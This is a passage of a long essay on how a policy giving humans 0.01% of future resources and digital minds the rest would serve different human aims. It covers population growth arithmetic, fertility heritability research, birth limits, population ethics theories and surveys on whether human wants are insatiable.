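A lasting line therefore needs little more than a human population that does not die out, which C can support. But a man who wants an unbroken line of sons to carry his name will almost certainly be disappointed in any population of steady size, because a line in which each man averages one son eventually ends. And someone who wants her line to last as long as physics permits has a linear aim, like someone who wants to live that long.

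### The arithmetic of growth

Now take the person who wants as many descendants as possible, and suppose that everyone keeps the resources an average person has today. If a population has room to grow *F*-fold and grows by a fraction *g* each year, it fills the room in

*T* = ln *F* / ln(1 + *g*) years.

In the worked example, humans have room to grow 10⁸-fold under C and 10¹²-fold under A.

| Growth per year | Years to fill C | Years to fill A | Extra years under A |
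|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18,400 | 27,600 | 9,200 |
| 1% | 1,850 | 2,780 | 930 |
| 3.5% | 540 | 800 | 270 |

If the number of descendants grows by 1% a year, ten thousand times more room delays the limit by about 930 years. The delay would be the same if the total were a million times larger, because it depends only on the ratio between the two shares. Steady exponential growth eventually outgrows any finite share, so a small share only brings the limit forward.

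Reducing what each person needs also only delays the limit. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical example, a unit of energy supports 120 times as much digital life as human life. If people uploaded their descendants at that rate, they would gain about 480 years at 1% growth. They would also have to decide what counts as a descendant, since Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind may be a new person or just the old person running twice. Wanting descendants to live well brings the limit closer. If everyone is to be a thousand times richer than people are now, the room under C runs out about 690 years sooner.

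Distance sets another limit. Ships that leave in all directions at a constant speed reach a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so after *t* years the territory grows by a fraction of about 3/*t* a year. That is 3% after a century, 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000, however fast the ships are. A population growing by 1% a year would therefore grow faster than its territory after 300 years. It would need the entire output of the Milky Way after about 5,600 years. In that time, light would have covered less than a tenth of the distance to the galaxy's far edge.

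C is still not a good outcome for a person who wants as many descendants as possible. When growth stops, there are ten thousand times as many people under A as under C, and it takes 930 years to produce them. The loss therefore looks small when measured in years but nearly total when measured in people. C is a much smaller loss for someone who mainly wants a growing family, or who hopes that nobody will ever have to tell her descendants to stop, since A would disappoint her too.

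### How many children people want

Hardly anyone asks for an unlimited number of children. Gallup telephoned 1,002 American adults in July 2025 and asked how many children an ideal family has. The average answer was 2.7, Deseret News (2025) reported, with 40% choosing two children, 27% three and 11% four. Another 4% chose five or more, according to the Catholic news service Zeale. In Gallup's 2023 polls, 2% chose six or more. The average ideal was higher, at 3.6, when Gallup first asked in 1936.

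These are opinions about families in general. Population Connection's *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility*, from a group that campaigns to slow population growth, quotes two senior Gallup researchers who warn against reading the answers as what people want for themselves. The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) and the polling company YouGov surveyed about 14,000 people in 14 countries about their own wishes. UNFPA (2025) reports that one person in five does not expect to have the number of children they want, and that most of these people expect to have fewer. Economic barriers were the leading reason, at 39%, and UN News (2025) lists gender inequality and fear of the future among the others. C would remove the shortage of money, so many would-be parents would be clearly better off than they are now.

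Yet modest wishes can add up to exponential growth. If couples averaged 2.7 children, and all of those children grew up to do the same, each generation would be 1.35 times the size of the last. With 30 years between generations, that is 1% a year, the rate that fills the human share in about 1,850 years. If couples had exactly two children, the population would gain only one more generation of the same size every 30 years, even if nobody ever died, and growing 10⁸-fold would take three billion years. For C, whether couples average two children or three matters far more than whether the share is 0.01% or 100%.

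The polls don't show how many children people in a very rich society would choose to have on average, because the people polled live in a world where a child takes a pregnancy and many years of work. If machines took over most of that, the ideal number might or might not rise a good deal.

### Large families by conviction

A few groups already grow much faster than 1% a year. The Amish, Protestant communities in North America that restrict their use of modern technology, have grown from roughly 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today, or 3.5% a year, with very few converts. Women in Israel's Haredi (strictly Orthodox Jewish) communities have between six and seven children on average. If the Amish kept growing at 3.5% a year, they would match today's world population in a little under 300 years and fill the human share under C about 540 years after that.

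Religious duties to have children are often smaller than the size of some religious families suggests. Jewish law treats "be fruitful, and multiply" in the Book of Genesis as a command, but the Mishnah, a legal collection from around 200 CE, records the school of Hillel's view that a man has done his duty once he has a son and a daughter. Later rabbis urged people to keep having children but named no number. The Catholic Church forbids contraception but sets no target. Members of the Quiverfull movement, American Protestants who take their name from a psalm that compares children to arrows in a quiver, leave the number to God. One saying attributed to Muhammad tells men to marry fertile women so that his followers will outnumber other peoples. Meeting this aim depends partly on how large other peoples are, and if digital peoples count, human births could not achieve it.

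Some pronatalists, who campaign for higher birth rates, openly want many descendants. The American couple Malcolm and Simone Collins have told journalists that if each of their descendants has eight children for eleven generations, the family will outnumber the people alive today. They are right, since 8¹¹ is 8.6 billion and early descendants marry outsiders, so the line multiplies by eight each generation. Once everybody is a descendant, eight children per couple would multiply the population only by four each generation, and the population would fill the human share under C in another 13 generations. Policy A would allow about seven more generations.

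### Will high fertility spread?

People in most of the world are having fewer children. Cuaresma and colleagues put the world average at 2.3 children per woman in 2023, down from 5.3 in the 1960s, and two-thirds of people live where fertility is too low to keep the population steady. Still, people from big families tend to have big families themselves, and several researchers have asked whether this will eventually reverse the decline.

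Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled small families as a lifestyle that people copy. As *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains, people in the model get their preferred family size from their parents, but the lifestyle they adopt can differ from that preference. At the start, 80% of people would prefer a small family but have nobody to imitate. Once a few small families appear, the lifestyle spreads quickly and births fall. The minority who still want large families then have more children, who share the preference, and fertility recovers. It stays low only if new small-family lifestyles keep appearing and attract people who were not drawn to the earlier ones.

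A more precise forecast comes from Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. The United Nations assumed that fertility in countries that have been through the decline would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation from the study of inherited traits:

change in *f* over five years = (*h*²/6) × (*θ* − *f*).

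Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, *h*² is the share of the variation in family size that genes explain, which they set at 0.3, and the 6 is the number of five-year steps in a generation. The quantity *θ* is the family size that the average *child* grows up in. It is larger than *f* because big families contain more of the children. If half of all women had no children and the other half had four, *f* would be 2 and *θ* would be 4.

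Collins and Page's median projection for 2100 is 2.21 children per woman and a population of 12.4 billion, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion under the original assumption. They assumed a spread of family sizes for which *θ* is always *f* + 1, so before random variation the equation adds 0.3 children per woman in every generation, whatever the starting level. Over three centuries that would add three children per woman, so the equation is unsuitable for projections that long. Collins and Page warn that new ways of living could slow or delay the rise.

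Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. In a Danish study of people born in 1968–69, the 8.8% with four or more siblings accounted for 15.1% of the group's births. But the count stopped at the end of 1994, when these people were about 26, so the result partly reflects who had children early. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link between parents' and children's family size was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s. Most studies of other rich countries, however, report a stable or growing link.

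The most direct reply is *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022). Suppose women in a high-fertility group have *F* daughters each on average, and a fraction *p* of the daughters keep to the group's ways. Without newcomers, the group grows only if *p* × *F* is above 1. If women average 1.2 daughters and 80% of the daughters keep to the group's ways, the product is 0.96 and the group shrinks, even though its women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves.

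Arenberg and colleagues also show that high-fertility groups are having fewer children than they used to. Births fell in all but two of 48 mostly poorer countries. They also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and type of settlement. Religious Americans born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, the same drop as among non-religious Americans. The share of Americans who report being religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

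This refutes the claim that inheritance *must* bring growth back, but growth could still return. A group whose women have three daughters each, roughly the Amish and Haredi level, keeps growing unless two-thirds of the daughters leave, and far fewer do at present. On the timescale of C, one such group is enough to fill the share. It would have to keep its way of life for dozens of generations, which few communities have ever done, but it could start late. *Long-term population projections* estimates that if fertility started to recover in 2175 instead of 2125, the world population could settle at 2 to 4 billion instead of 8 billion. At 1% annual growth, starting from 2 billion instead of 8 billion would delay filling any share by only about 140 years.

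### The garden-debris reactor

If growth does return, someone may have to limit births, and Shulman and Bostrom discuss such limits for digital minds. They imagine humans who could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Some people would make enormous numbers of children they could not support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom expect societies would respond with new laws. Before creating a child, parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or the state might issue a fixed number of permits.

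They then apply the same reasoning to digital minds, who really could reproduce that fast. They rely on two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under these principles, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came into existence. So if a rule would be acceptable for humans who could have a baby every few minutes, it may also be acceptable for software that can copy itself every few minutes, because the reason for the rule is the speed of reproduction.

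Bostrom and Shulman compare this to campaign finance law, which can restrict what billionaires spend on political speech without denying that they have freedom of speech. They add that a firm making digital minds for profit may lack a parent's ordinary sympathy for a child, so the rules should also prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough.

The weak point is the step from saying that people would probably regulate the reactor to saying that they would be right to. Governments have imposed many birth rules that were wrong. Shulman and Bostrom word their conclusion conditionally, but the condition still needs an argument. The best one is probably that unlimited births would leave other people, including the new children, without enough to live on.

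### Limits on human births

That argument applies to humans as well. A human population with a fixed share of resources is in the same position as the owners of the reactor, except that it grows more slowly. Bostrom and Shulman say that a universal basic income would require rules on AI reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run", and humans would need such rules in the very long run. If the rules are fair to digital minds because unlimited copying harms everybody else, humans cannot claim an exemption once their own growth causes the same harm.

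Whether such rules would violate reproductive liberty depends on what that liberty includes. Governments at a United Nations conference in Tehran in 1968 declared that parents have a basic human right to decide "freely and responsibly" on the number and spacing of their children. People who stress "freely" see any limit as a violation. The philosopher Sarah Conly, who stresses responsibility, argues in *One Child* (2016) that a person's basic interest in having a family does not extend to more than one child when larger families would seriously harm others.

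C by itself forbids no births, and bonds would restrict almost no one at first. A parent who had to set aside enough for a child to live at today's average standard would give up one part in a hundred million of her holding. Bonds would restrict people generations later, and unevenly. Families that had multiplied would run out of money for bonds while other families were still rich, so a woman might be unable to afford a child because her great-grandparents had so many. Quotas avoid that by giving everyone the same allowance, but they restrict people centuries before there is any shortage. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding suggested a middle course in which every woman would receive certificates for about 2.2 children and could sell what she did not use. People who wanted ten children could still have them if they could afford the certificates and enough others wanted none.

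Appeals to conscience may not limit family size. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that if a society only asks people to have fewer children, those who ignore the request will have more, and their descendants will replace those of the people who listened. He assumed that children take after their parents, so his argument holds only where Arenberg and colleagues' *p* × *F* is above 1 for the people who ignore the request.

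Human and digital reproduction differ most in how limits on them can be enforced. China's one-child policy led to forced abortions and sterilizations, and *The mediating role of trust in government in intergenerational transmission of fertility* notes that significantly more boys than girls were born while it was in force. An authority can stop unauthorized copying of digital minds by withholding the hardware they would run on. Human conception needs no hardware, so an authority can limit it only by controlling people's bodies or penalizing parents afterwards, and a penalty that makes parents poorer also harms the child. A birth limit with the same terms for both could therefore be much harsher for humans, at least while they reproduce as they do now.

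## Do humans who want the most total welfare lose when digital minds get the rest?

Unlike a woman who wants many descendants of her own, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may not mind whose lives they are or what kind of body they have. Her aim also has no limit, and by the arithmetic for linear aims, the 0.01% of all resources that humans have under policy C can by itself give her only 0.01% of what she wants. If digital minds use the other 99.99% for happy lives, she gets nearly everything she wants from them.

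### Why more lives mean more value

On the total view, only total welfare matters. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write total welfare as the number of lives multiplied by their average welfare. They imagine ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. Raising everyone to 2 adds ten billion units. Creating *n* new people with a welfare of 1.5 adds 1.5*n* units, so on the total view, creating them is better than raising everyone to 2 if *n* is more than about 6.7 billion.

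The total view values resources linearly because, although one person can benefit only so much from more resources, those resources can also support more people. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, five times the count used earlier. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

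The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this well-known drawback the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level views avoid it by subtracting a fixed amount from each life's welfare, so a new life adds value only if its welfare exceeds that amount. Prioritarian views give extra weight to people who are badly off, so adding welfare to a life matters less the better that life already is. On both kinds of view, twice as many lives of the same quality still have twice the value, so most of what follows applies to them too.

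### Why she might prefer policy C

Suppose the woman who holds the total view believes that digital minds will live well. If she controlled everything, she would use it to build super-beneficiaries rather than to provide human comforts. Her ideal is close to policy B, and policy C differs from B only by the 0.01% that goes to humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that failing to create such beings would itself be an existential catastrophe on many views that value creating good new lives.

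So this linear aim, unlike the wish for a human galaxy, is not an objection to C. Someone who holds it might complain that humans get too much.

### How well digital minds use their share

The reply assumes that digital minds will do with their resources roughly what she would have done. Let *q* be the value they achieve, by her standards, as a fraction of what she would have achieved with the same resources. If she also directs the human share, C is worth

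0.0001 + 0.9999*q*

of her best outcome. With a human share of *s*, the general formula is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

| *q* | Human share 0.01% | Human share 10% | Human share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90.001% | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50.005% | 55% | 75% |
| One in a million | 0.0101% | 10.0001% | 50.00005% |

Making the human share a thousand times larger raises the value of the outcome by one percentage point when *q* = 0.9, but makes the outcome almost a thousand times better when *q* is one in a million. The two terms of the formula are equal when *q* is about one in ten thousand. Above that, more of the value by her standards comes from the digital minds' share than from the human share, however little the digital minds care about her aims.

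The 0.01% threshold for preferring C to a gamble on winning everything is the same for any *q* below 1, but she has less at stake as *q* rises. At *q* = 0.9, she would prefer C even to a certainty of winning everything if the conflict destroyed more than a tenth of the resources.

### Doubts about digital welfare

If digital minds feel nothing, a universe full of them may contain no welfare, and *q* is zero. A person who gives this an even chance should not set *q* at 0.5 for that reason alone, because she has to compare C with what she would do herself, and she would have the same doubt about that.

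In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical example, a unit of energy supports 120 times as much digital life as human life. If she thinks digital minds have an even chance of being conscious, and that their lives would then be as good as ours, using the unit for them brings 60 times the expected welfare of using it for humans. She would fill the universe with digital minds unless she put the chance below one in 120. C may turn out to be a disaster for her, but she would have taken the same gamble herself. Doubt about whether digital minds are conscious gives her a reason to want a larger human share only if the doubt is very strong, or if she is unwilling to stake so much on one uncertain fact.

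A digital mind might have welfare without being conscious, if welfare consists in getting what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom note that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness, and that a digital mind could clearly have preferences if preferences are understood functionally.

### Which experiences are best?

A more serious problem arises even if digital minds are conscious and want to maximize welfare. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who wrote both Forethought essays used here, argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that ethics has many "free parameters", choices that a general theory leaves open. Two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize happiness minus suffering, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds nobody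 has had. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why two people who reflect from different starting points should answer all these questions the same way if there are no objective facts about value.

Shulman and Bostrom's list of super-beneficiaries shows how widely plans for maximizing total welfare can differ. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, the best plan is to create a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, the best plan is to create a few giant ones. The theory of welfare matters too. On a simple preference theory, a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist is perfectly well off, but it may have no welfare at all if only pleasure counts.

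Small disagreements matter because someone with a linear aim has reason to find the single most efficient arrangement of matter and copy it everywhere. A mistake in the design is then repeated in every galaxy. Forethought offers a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand scores above 0.48. If *q* worked like this, digital minds would need to score about 0.98 on each of the five factors for *q* to reach 0.9.

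How low *q* could be depends on how much better the best use of resources is than an ordinary good one. Forethought expects the difference to be very large, as it is between the largest fortunes or cities and ordinary ones. One piece of evidence is a survey in which more than half of people said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a twofold difference would lower *q* only to 0.5. For *q* to reach one in a million, the best experiences would have to lie far outside what humans can report, or the effects of several disagreements would have to multiply, such as six that each reduce *q* tenfold. Neither is absurd, but the survey is no evidence for a *q* that low.

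*q* might stay high if goodness is a property of experiences that whoever has them can detect directly, a theory that Forethought describes. Minds that explored many experiences would then tend to agree on which were best, and digital minds could find the best ones while looking only for their own enjoyment. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this theory but advise against confidence in it. They add that the best experiences might be available only to minds unlike the ones searching for them.

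In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects that if humanity survives, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. His estimate is for civilization as a whole, not for *q*, but it suggests that a low *q* would not be unusual. Even a very low *q* need not mean an empty universe. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best might be at least as good as our own world with all its suffering removed. In the earlier example, where the economy grows a trillionfold, one millionth of the best outcome is still at least a million times what today's resources achieve.

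### Minds with other plans

Digital minds may not be trying to maximize welfare. Even a super-beneficiary may prefer to build monuments or prove theorems, and Forethought notes that even self-interested wishes can be linear, such as a wish for more and more shrines to oneself. Welfare would then be a by-product, and pursuing other aims tends to produce far less welfare than pursuing it directly.

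Competition could also keep digital lives short or poor. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which digital workers multiply until their wages barely pay for their hardware, and owners erase older minds to make room for more productive ones. Giving digital minds 99.99% of resources does not prevent this, because the resources belong to them as a group and the group may treat its members badly. Misery could even outweigh happiness, making *q* negative. A *q* of −0.0001 would be enough to cancel everything the holder achieved with the human share.

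Two further attitudes bring *q* to zero whatever digital minds do. The first is to count only human welfare. This is no longer the total view, which counts everyone's, but it is still linear, and C gives its holder 0.01% unless she counts some digital minds, such as uploaded people, as human. Shulman and Bostrom mention philosophers who think a species may favour its own members, as states favour their own citizens, and they warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppression. They also consider a milder principle, that we owe more to those who share our communities. But a digital assistant or colleague may share more of our community than a human stranger on another continent does.

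The second attitude is to care that humans themselves bring about the good. Here *q* depends heavily on what counts as bringing it about. If humans design the first digital minds well, a founder may see everything that follows as partly humanity's work, and her *q* could be close to 1. If she wants humans to keep making the decisions, her *q* is zero.

### Would other humans do any better?

So far the comparison has been with an outcome in which one person decides how to use the whole universe. Policy A instead gives everything to eight billion humans, most of whom would use it differently than she would.

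Let *h* be the value, by her standards, that humans in general would achieve with their resources, and let *q* again be the value that digital minds would achieve. A is worth *h*, and C is worth 0.0001*h* + 0.9999*q*. C is therefore worth 0.9999(*q* − *h*) more than A, so she prefers C whenever digital minds would use the resources better than other humans would. If *h* and *q* are both one in a million, she loses nothing by getting C instead of A, though both outcomes are nearly worthless compared with her ideal.

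Present behaviour does not suggest that *h* would be high. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return, although spending more on themselves would hardly make much difference to them. It also says that, from a total utilitarian perspective, the shift to smaller families has arguably caused an enormous loss of well-being. If American women had continued to average four children, the country would now have more than a billion people, but hardly anyone regards the absence of these additional people as a loss.

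The comparison could still favour humans, who are known to be conscious and share much of the woman's psychology. But people can choose what digital minds are like before creating them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could start with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motivation to act on it. A supporter of the total view therefore has more to gain from influencing how engineers design these minds than from arguing over whether humans get 0.01% or 1%.

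### Averages and ceilings

Not everyone who cares about welfare in general is linear. Greaves writes in *Population axiology* that every existing theory of how to compare populations faces objections that look serious because, as mathematical proofs show, no theory can satisfy all of the principles that people find compelling. Alternatives to the total view give up different principles and lead to different conclusions about the human share.

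The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare. Suppose that *Z* people have already lived, with an average welfare of *z*, and that we add *n* people with a welfare of *w*. The new average is

*z* + (*w* − *z*) × *n*/(*n* + *Z*).

The last fraction approaches 1 as *n* grows, so the aim is satiable in the number of lives. If *Z* is the 117 billion humans ever born, the human share in the worked example could support 8 × 10¹⁷ people at today's standard of living, enough to bring the fraction above 99.9999%. Adding more people would then barely raise the average. This holds even if digital minds feel nothing, which would be a catastrophe on the total view.

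If digital minds are conscious, though, their welfare almost entirely determines the average. If they are happier than humans, a human share of zero gives the highest average, but eight billion humans with lives worth living, among a trillion trillion digital minds, would lower it by at most eight parts in a quadrillion. If digital minds are less happy than humans, a modest increase in the human share won't make up for it.

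This changes if the universe already contains an enormous number of other minds. When *Z* is much larger than *n*, the fraction is close to *n*/*Z*, which rises in proportion to *n*. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large enough unaffected population, the average view has the same implications as a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average welfare. They count past humans, past animals and distant aliens, and think it plausible that these beings far outnumber everyone our civilization could affect. If they are right, the average view is linear in practice and the *q* formula applies again, with welfare measured from that average instead of from zero.

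The philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described views on which added lives matter less as numbers grow. According to *Population Ethics*, these variable value views resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Ng's version multiplies average welfare by (1 − *k*ⁿ)/(1 − *k*), where *n* is the number of lives and *k* is slightly less than 1, so each life counts *k* times as much as the one before. If *k* is set so that the multiplier can never exceed a trillion, the human share under C is easily enough to reach that ceiling. After that, only average welfare matters, so the conclusions are those of the average view, which is sensitive to large populations elsewhere.

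A person might instead put a ceiling on how much good *our* civilization can add, and think that a wonderful society around one star would reach at least half of that ceiling. The human share would then be ample. But Forethought points out that if she scores good and bad separately, by the same rule, one star system's worth of misery anywhere in the universe would also reach at least half of the worst possible score, enough to cancel at least half of the best possible one. She should then care much more about preventing digital minds from creating suffering than about the human share.

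### People who already exist

Person-affecting views deny that we have a reason to add happy lives to the world. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality "is about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, before any digital minds exist, nobody has a duty to create them, and creating them is wrong if it would harm existing humans. The ideal human share is then as much as existing people can benefit from. That could be small if their wants can be satisfied, or nearly everything if they upload themselves and use the resources to live ever more subjective years.

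Once super-beneficiaries exist, a person-affecting view no longer has a reason to leave out their happiness, and a version that simply adds up benefits may favour giving them almost everything. This holds even if their number doesn't grow, because they can use extra hardware to run faster. The human share therefore depends on whether people decide how to divide resources before or after they create such minds, which is one reason to decide beforehand.

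Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject the strict version, because it implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight but not absolute priority, and a human share of 0.01% might satisfy it if existing people's wants are satiable. Shulman and Bostrom also think that someone unsure which theory is right should probably reserve at least some resources for existing humans. But this depends on how she handles her uncertainty. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that if she maximizes expected moral value, the total and critical-level views increasingly determine her choices as more lives are at stake, even if she thinks those views are unlikely to be true. With whole galaxies at stake, that method could leave humans with nothing.

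### Counting groups

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looked for a theory that counts only welfare but still objects to replacing humanity. This is difficult because replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare, raises both total and average welfare. If such replacements continue until no humans are left, every step looks like an improvement.

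Hong's solution is to give priority to groups that are worse off, as prioritarians do with individuals. The value of an outcome is

*g*(welfare of digital minds) + *g*(welfare of humans),

where *g* is a function with diminishing returns. When digital minds already have a great deal of welfare, a little more for humans can add more value than a lot more for digital minds. If *g* is the square root and digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best human share is about 0.1%. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, it is about 0.01%, exactly as in policy C.

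The match with C depends on the square root. With the cube root and the same efficiency of 10,000, the best human share is about 1%. With the logarithm, it is half, however efficient digital minds are. The square root also protects humans only weakly from replacement. On Hong's formula, C is only 0.005% better than giving digital minds everything, so a slight doubt about the theory could outweigh the difference. The logarithm makes human extinction infinitely bad, but its supporters would find C's human share far too small.

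Hong adds that outcomes containing different groups cannot be ranked against each other, because otherwise we could improve the world just by dividing people into more groups. The theory therefore cannot rank C against a future in which nobody creates digital minds, but it can rank C against replacing humanity, since humans already exist and belong to both histories.

The theory also needs a rule for what counts as a group. Hong suggests looking for features that explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. But Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, so the same rule might divide them into many groups. With the logarithm, every group gets an equal share. With two groups, humans would get half of everything, but with 9,999 kinds of digital mind, humans would be back to 0.01%.

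## How many people have aims without a limit?

Researchers have asked people how much money they would want in an ideal life, how happy they are, and whether a world with more people in it is better, but nobody has asked a representative sample what they would do with a galaxy. The answers suggest that most people want fairly little for themselves. They are much weaker evidence about aims that reach beyond a person's own life, which are the aims that policy C, with its 0.01% share for humans, is most likely to frustrate.

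### Money for an ideal life

Economics textbooks often state that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this claim in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, surveying 7,860 people in 42 community samples from 33 countries. Each person imagined an absolutely ideal life and considered how much money it would take. They then chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries, with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion (Reynolds 2022, *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*). The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

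In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Under a quarter of all respondents chose $100 billion, with shares ranging from 8% in China to 32% in the United States and 39% in Indonesia. Many people chose prizes between $1 million and $10 million and few chose $1 billion, but the number rose again at $100 billion. This pattern suggests that most people had a rough figure in mind, while a minority would have taken the largest prize offered, whatever its size.

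People in that minority were more likely to be young and to live in cities, and they placed more value on power, success and independence. Reynolds adds that gender, class, education and political ideology made no difference. The $100 billion prize was also more popular in countries that put the group before the individual and accept large differences in power, although Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) names China as an exception. A country's level of economic development had no clear effect. People who chose the $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, but most of them wanted it for themselves.

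These people are less of a problem for C than the phrase "unlimited wants" suggests. In the earlier example, C gives each person a hundred million times what the average person has today. Average world income is roughly $14,000 a year, so each person would receive about $1.4 trillion a year at today's prices. The top prize would be less than a month of that income.

The lottery question also does not distinguish resource-hungry aims from others. A woman whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth should choose $100 billion, because a larger free prize is always a little better for her. Someone whose satisfaction rises linearly with wealth should choose it too. But policy C gives the first person 67% of what she could have gained under policy A, in which humans get everything, and gives the second 0.01%. The share of people with resource-hungry wants for their own lives is therefore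 probably well below a quarter.

### Always two goods short

Some economists replied that Bain and Bongiorno had overlooked earlier evidence. Richard Easterlin, an economist known for his work on happiness, had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 in which people saw a list of ten goods, such as a second car, a vacation home and travel abroad, and reported which they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as people's incomes rose, they went on wanting about two more goods than they owned. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain objects that Easterlin used selected parts of the data, sometimes used education as a stand-in for income even though respondents had reported their incomes, and treated some statistically insignificant results as findings.

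*Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) reanalyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Economics journals have been reluctant to publish the reanalysis. According to Bain, editors and reviewers told him that ten goods can't include everything a person might want, and one editor said that hardly any economist believes in literal insatiability anyway.

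Bain is a party to this dispute, and the first objection is a good one. A rich man who owns all ten goods on the list has to report no unfulfilled wants, even if he would love a yacht, so a short list may make rich people look more contented than they are. Bain answers that journals published Easterlin's work despite the same flaw, and that on broader questions in the same surveys, only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that pays much more than average. The second answer is more convincing because those questions aren't limited to a fixed list of goods.

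But even if Easterlin was right, his kind of insatiability would not count against C. Someone who always wants two more goods than she has will be two goods short under both A and C, so she loses nothing by getting the smaller share. C is much worse than A only for someone whose target is large to begin with, rather than one that rises with her income.

People's wants seem to change over time, which is one reason not to read too much into the $10 million figure. In *The increasing cost of happiness*, Morris, Kettlewell and Glozier (2021) used data on Australian households from 2001 to 2019 to estimate the income at which gains in happiness slow most sharply. That income rose faster than inflation. If the amount people find "enough" can rise noticeably within nineteen years, we can't assume it will stay the same while the economy grows a trillionfold.

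### Does happiness level off?

Research on income and happiness seems at first to contradict Bain and Bongiorno. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) found that average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. His data came from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them several times a day to rate how they felt at that moment. By contrast, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped improving at an income of about $75,000.

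The two sides then analysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that happiness stopped rising with income only for the least happy 15 to 20% of people, at about $100,000. Above that income, it kept rising at the same rate for people in the middle and rose faster for the happiest. They attributed the older result to Kahneman and Deaton's use of yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled a lot. Rich respondents gave nearly the highest possible score, so the answers could identify miserable people but not distinguish contented people from delighted ones. As with Easterlin's ten goods, the want looked satiable because the scale was too short.

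Later work has not settled whether wellbeing levels off as income rises. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found only weak evidence that happiness levels off, even for the unhappiest people. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) analysed life satisfaction among more than a million people with methods that assume no particular curve. It found strong evidence that life satisfaction levels off above a household income of £40,000 in Britain and €50,000 in Germany, after adjusting for household size, but no evidence that it does so in the United States.

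Very rich people are harder to study. For *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared his American sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 2,129 and one of only 49. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, the wealthy rated their life satisfaction at close to 6 out of 7, while people with low incomes rated theirs just above 4. Killingsworth published the study himself, and it has not been peer reviewed, according to Xataka On's *To No One's Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does*. A psychology post from the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning cites an international survey of more than 2,000 millionaires in which wealth beyond the first million barely predicted happiness. Both results could be true if becoming a millionaire makes people a good deal happier but further wealth adds very little.

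### Why turn down free money?

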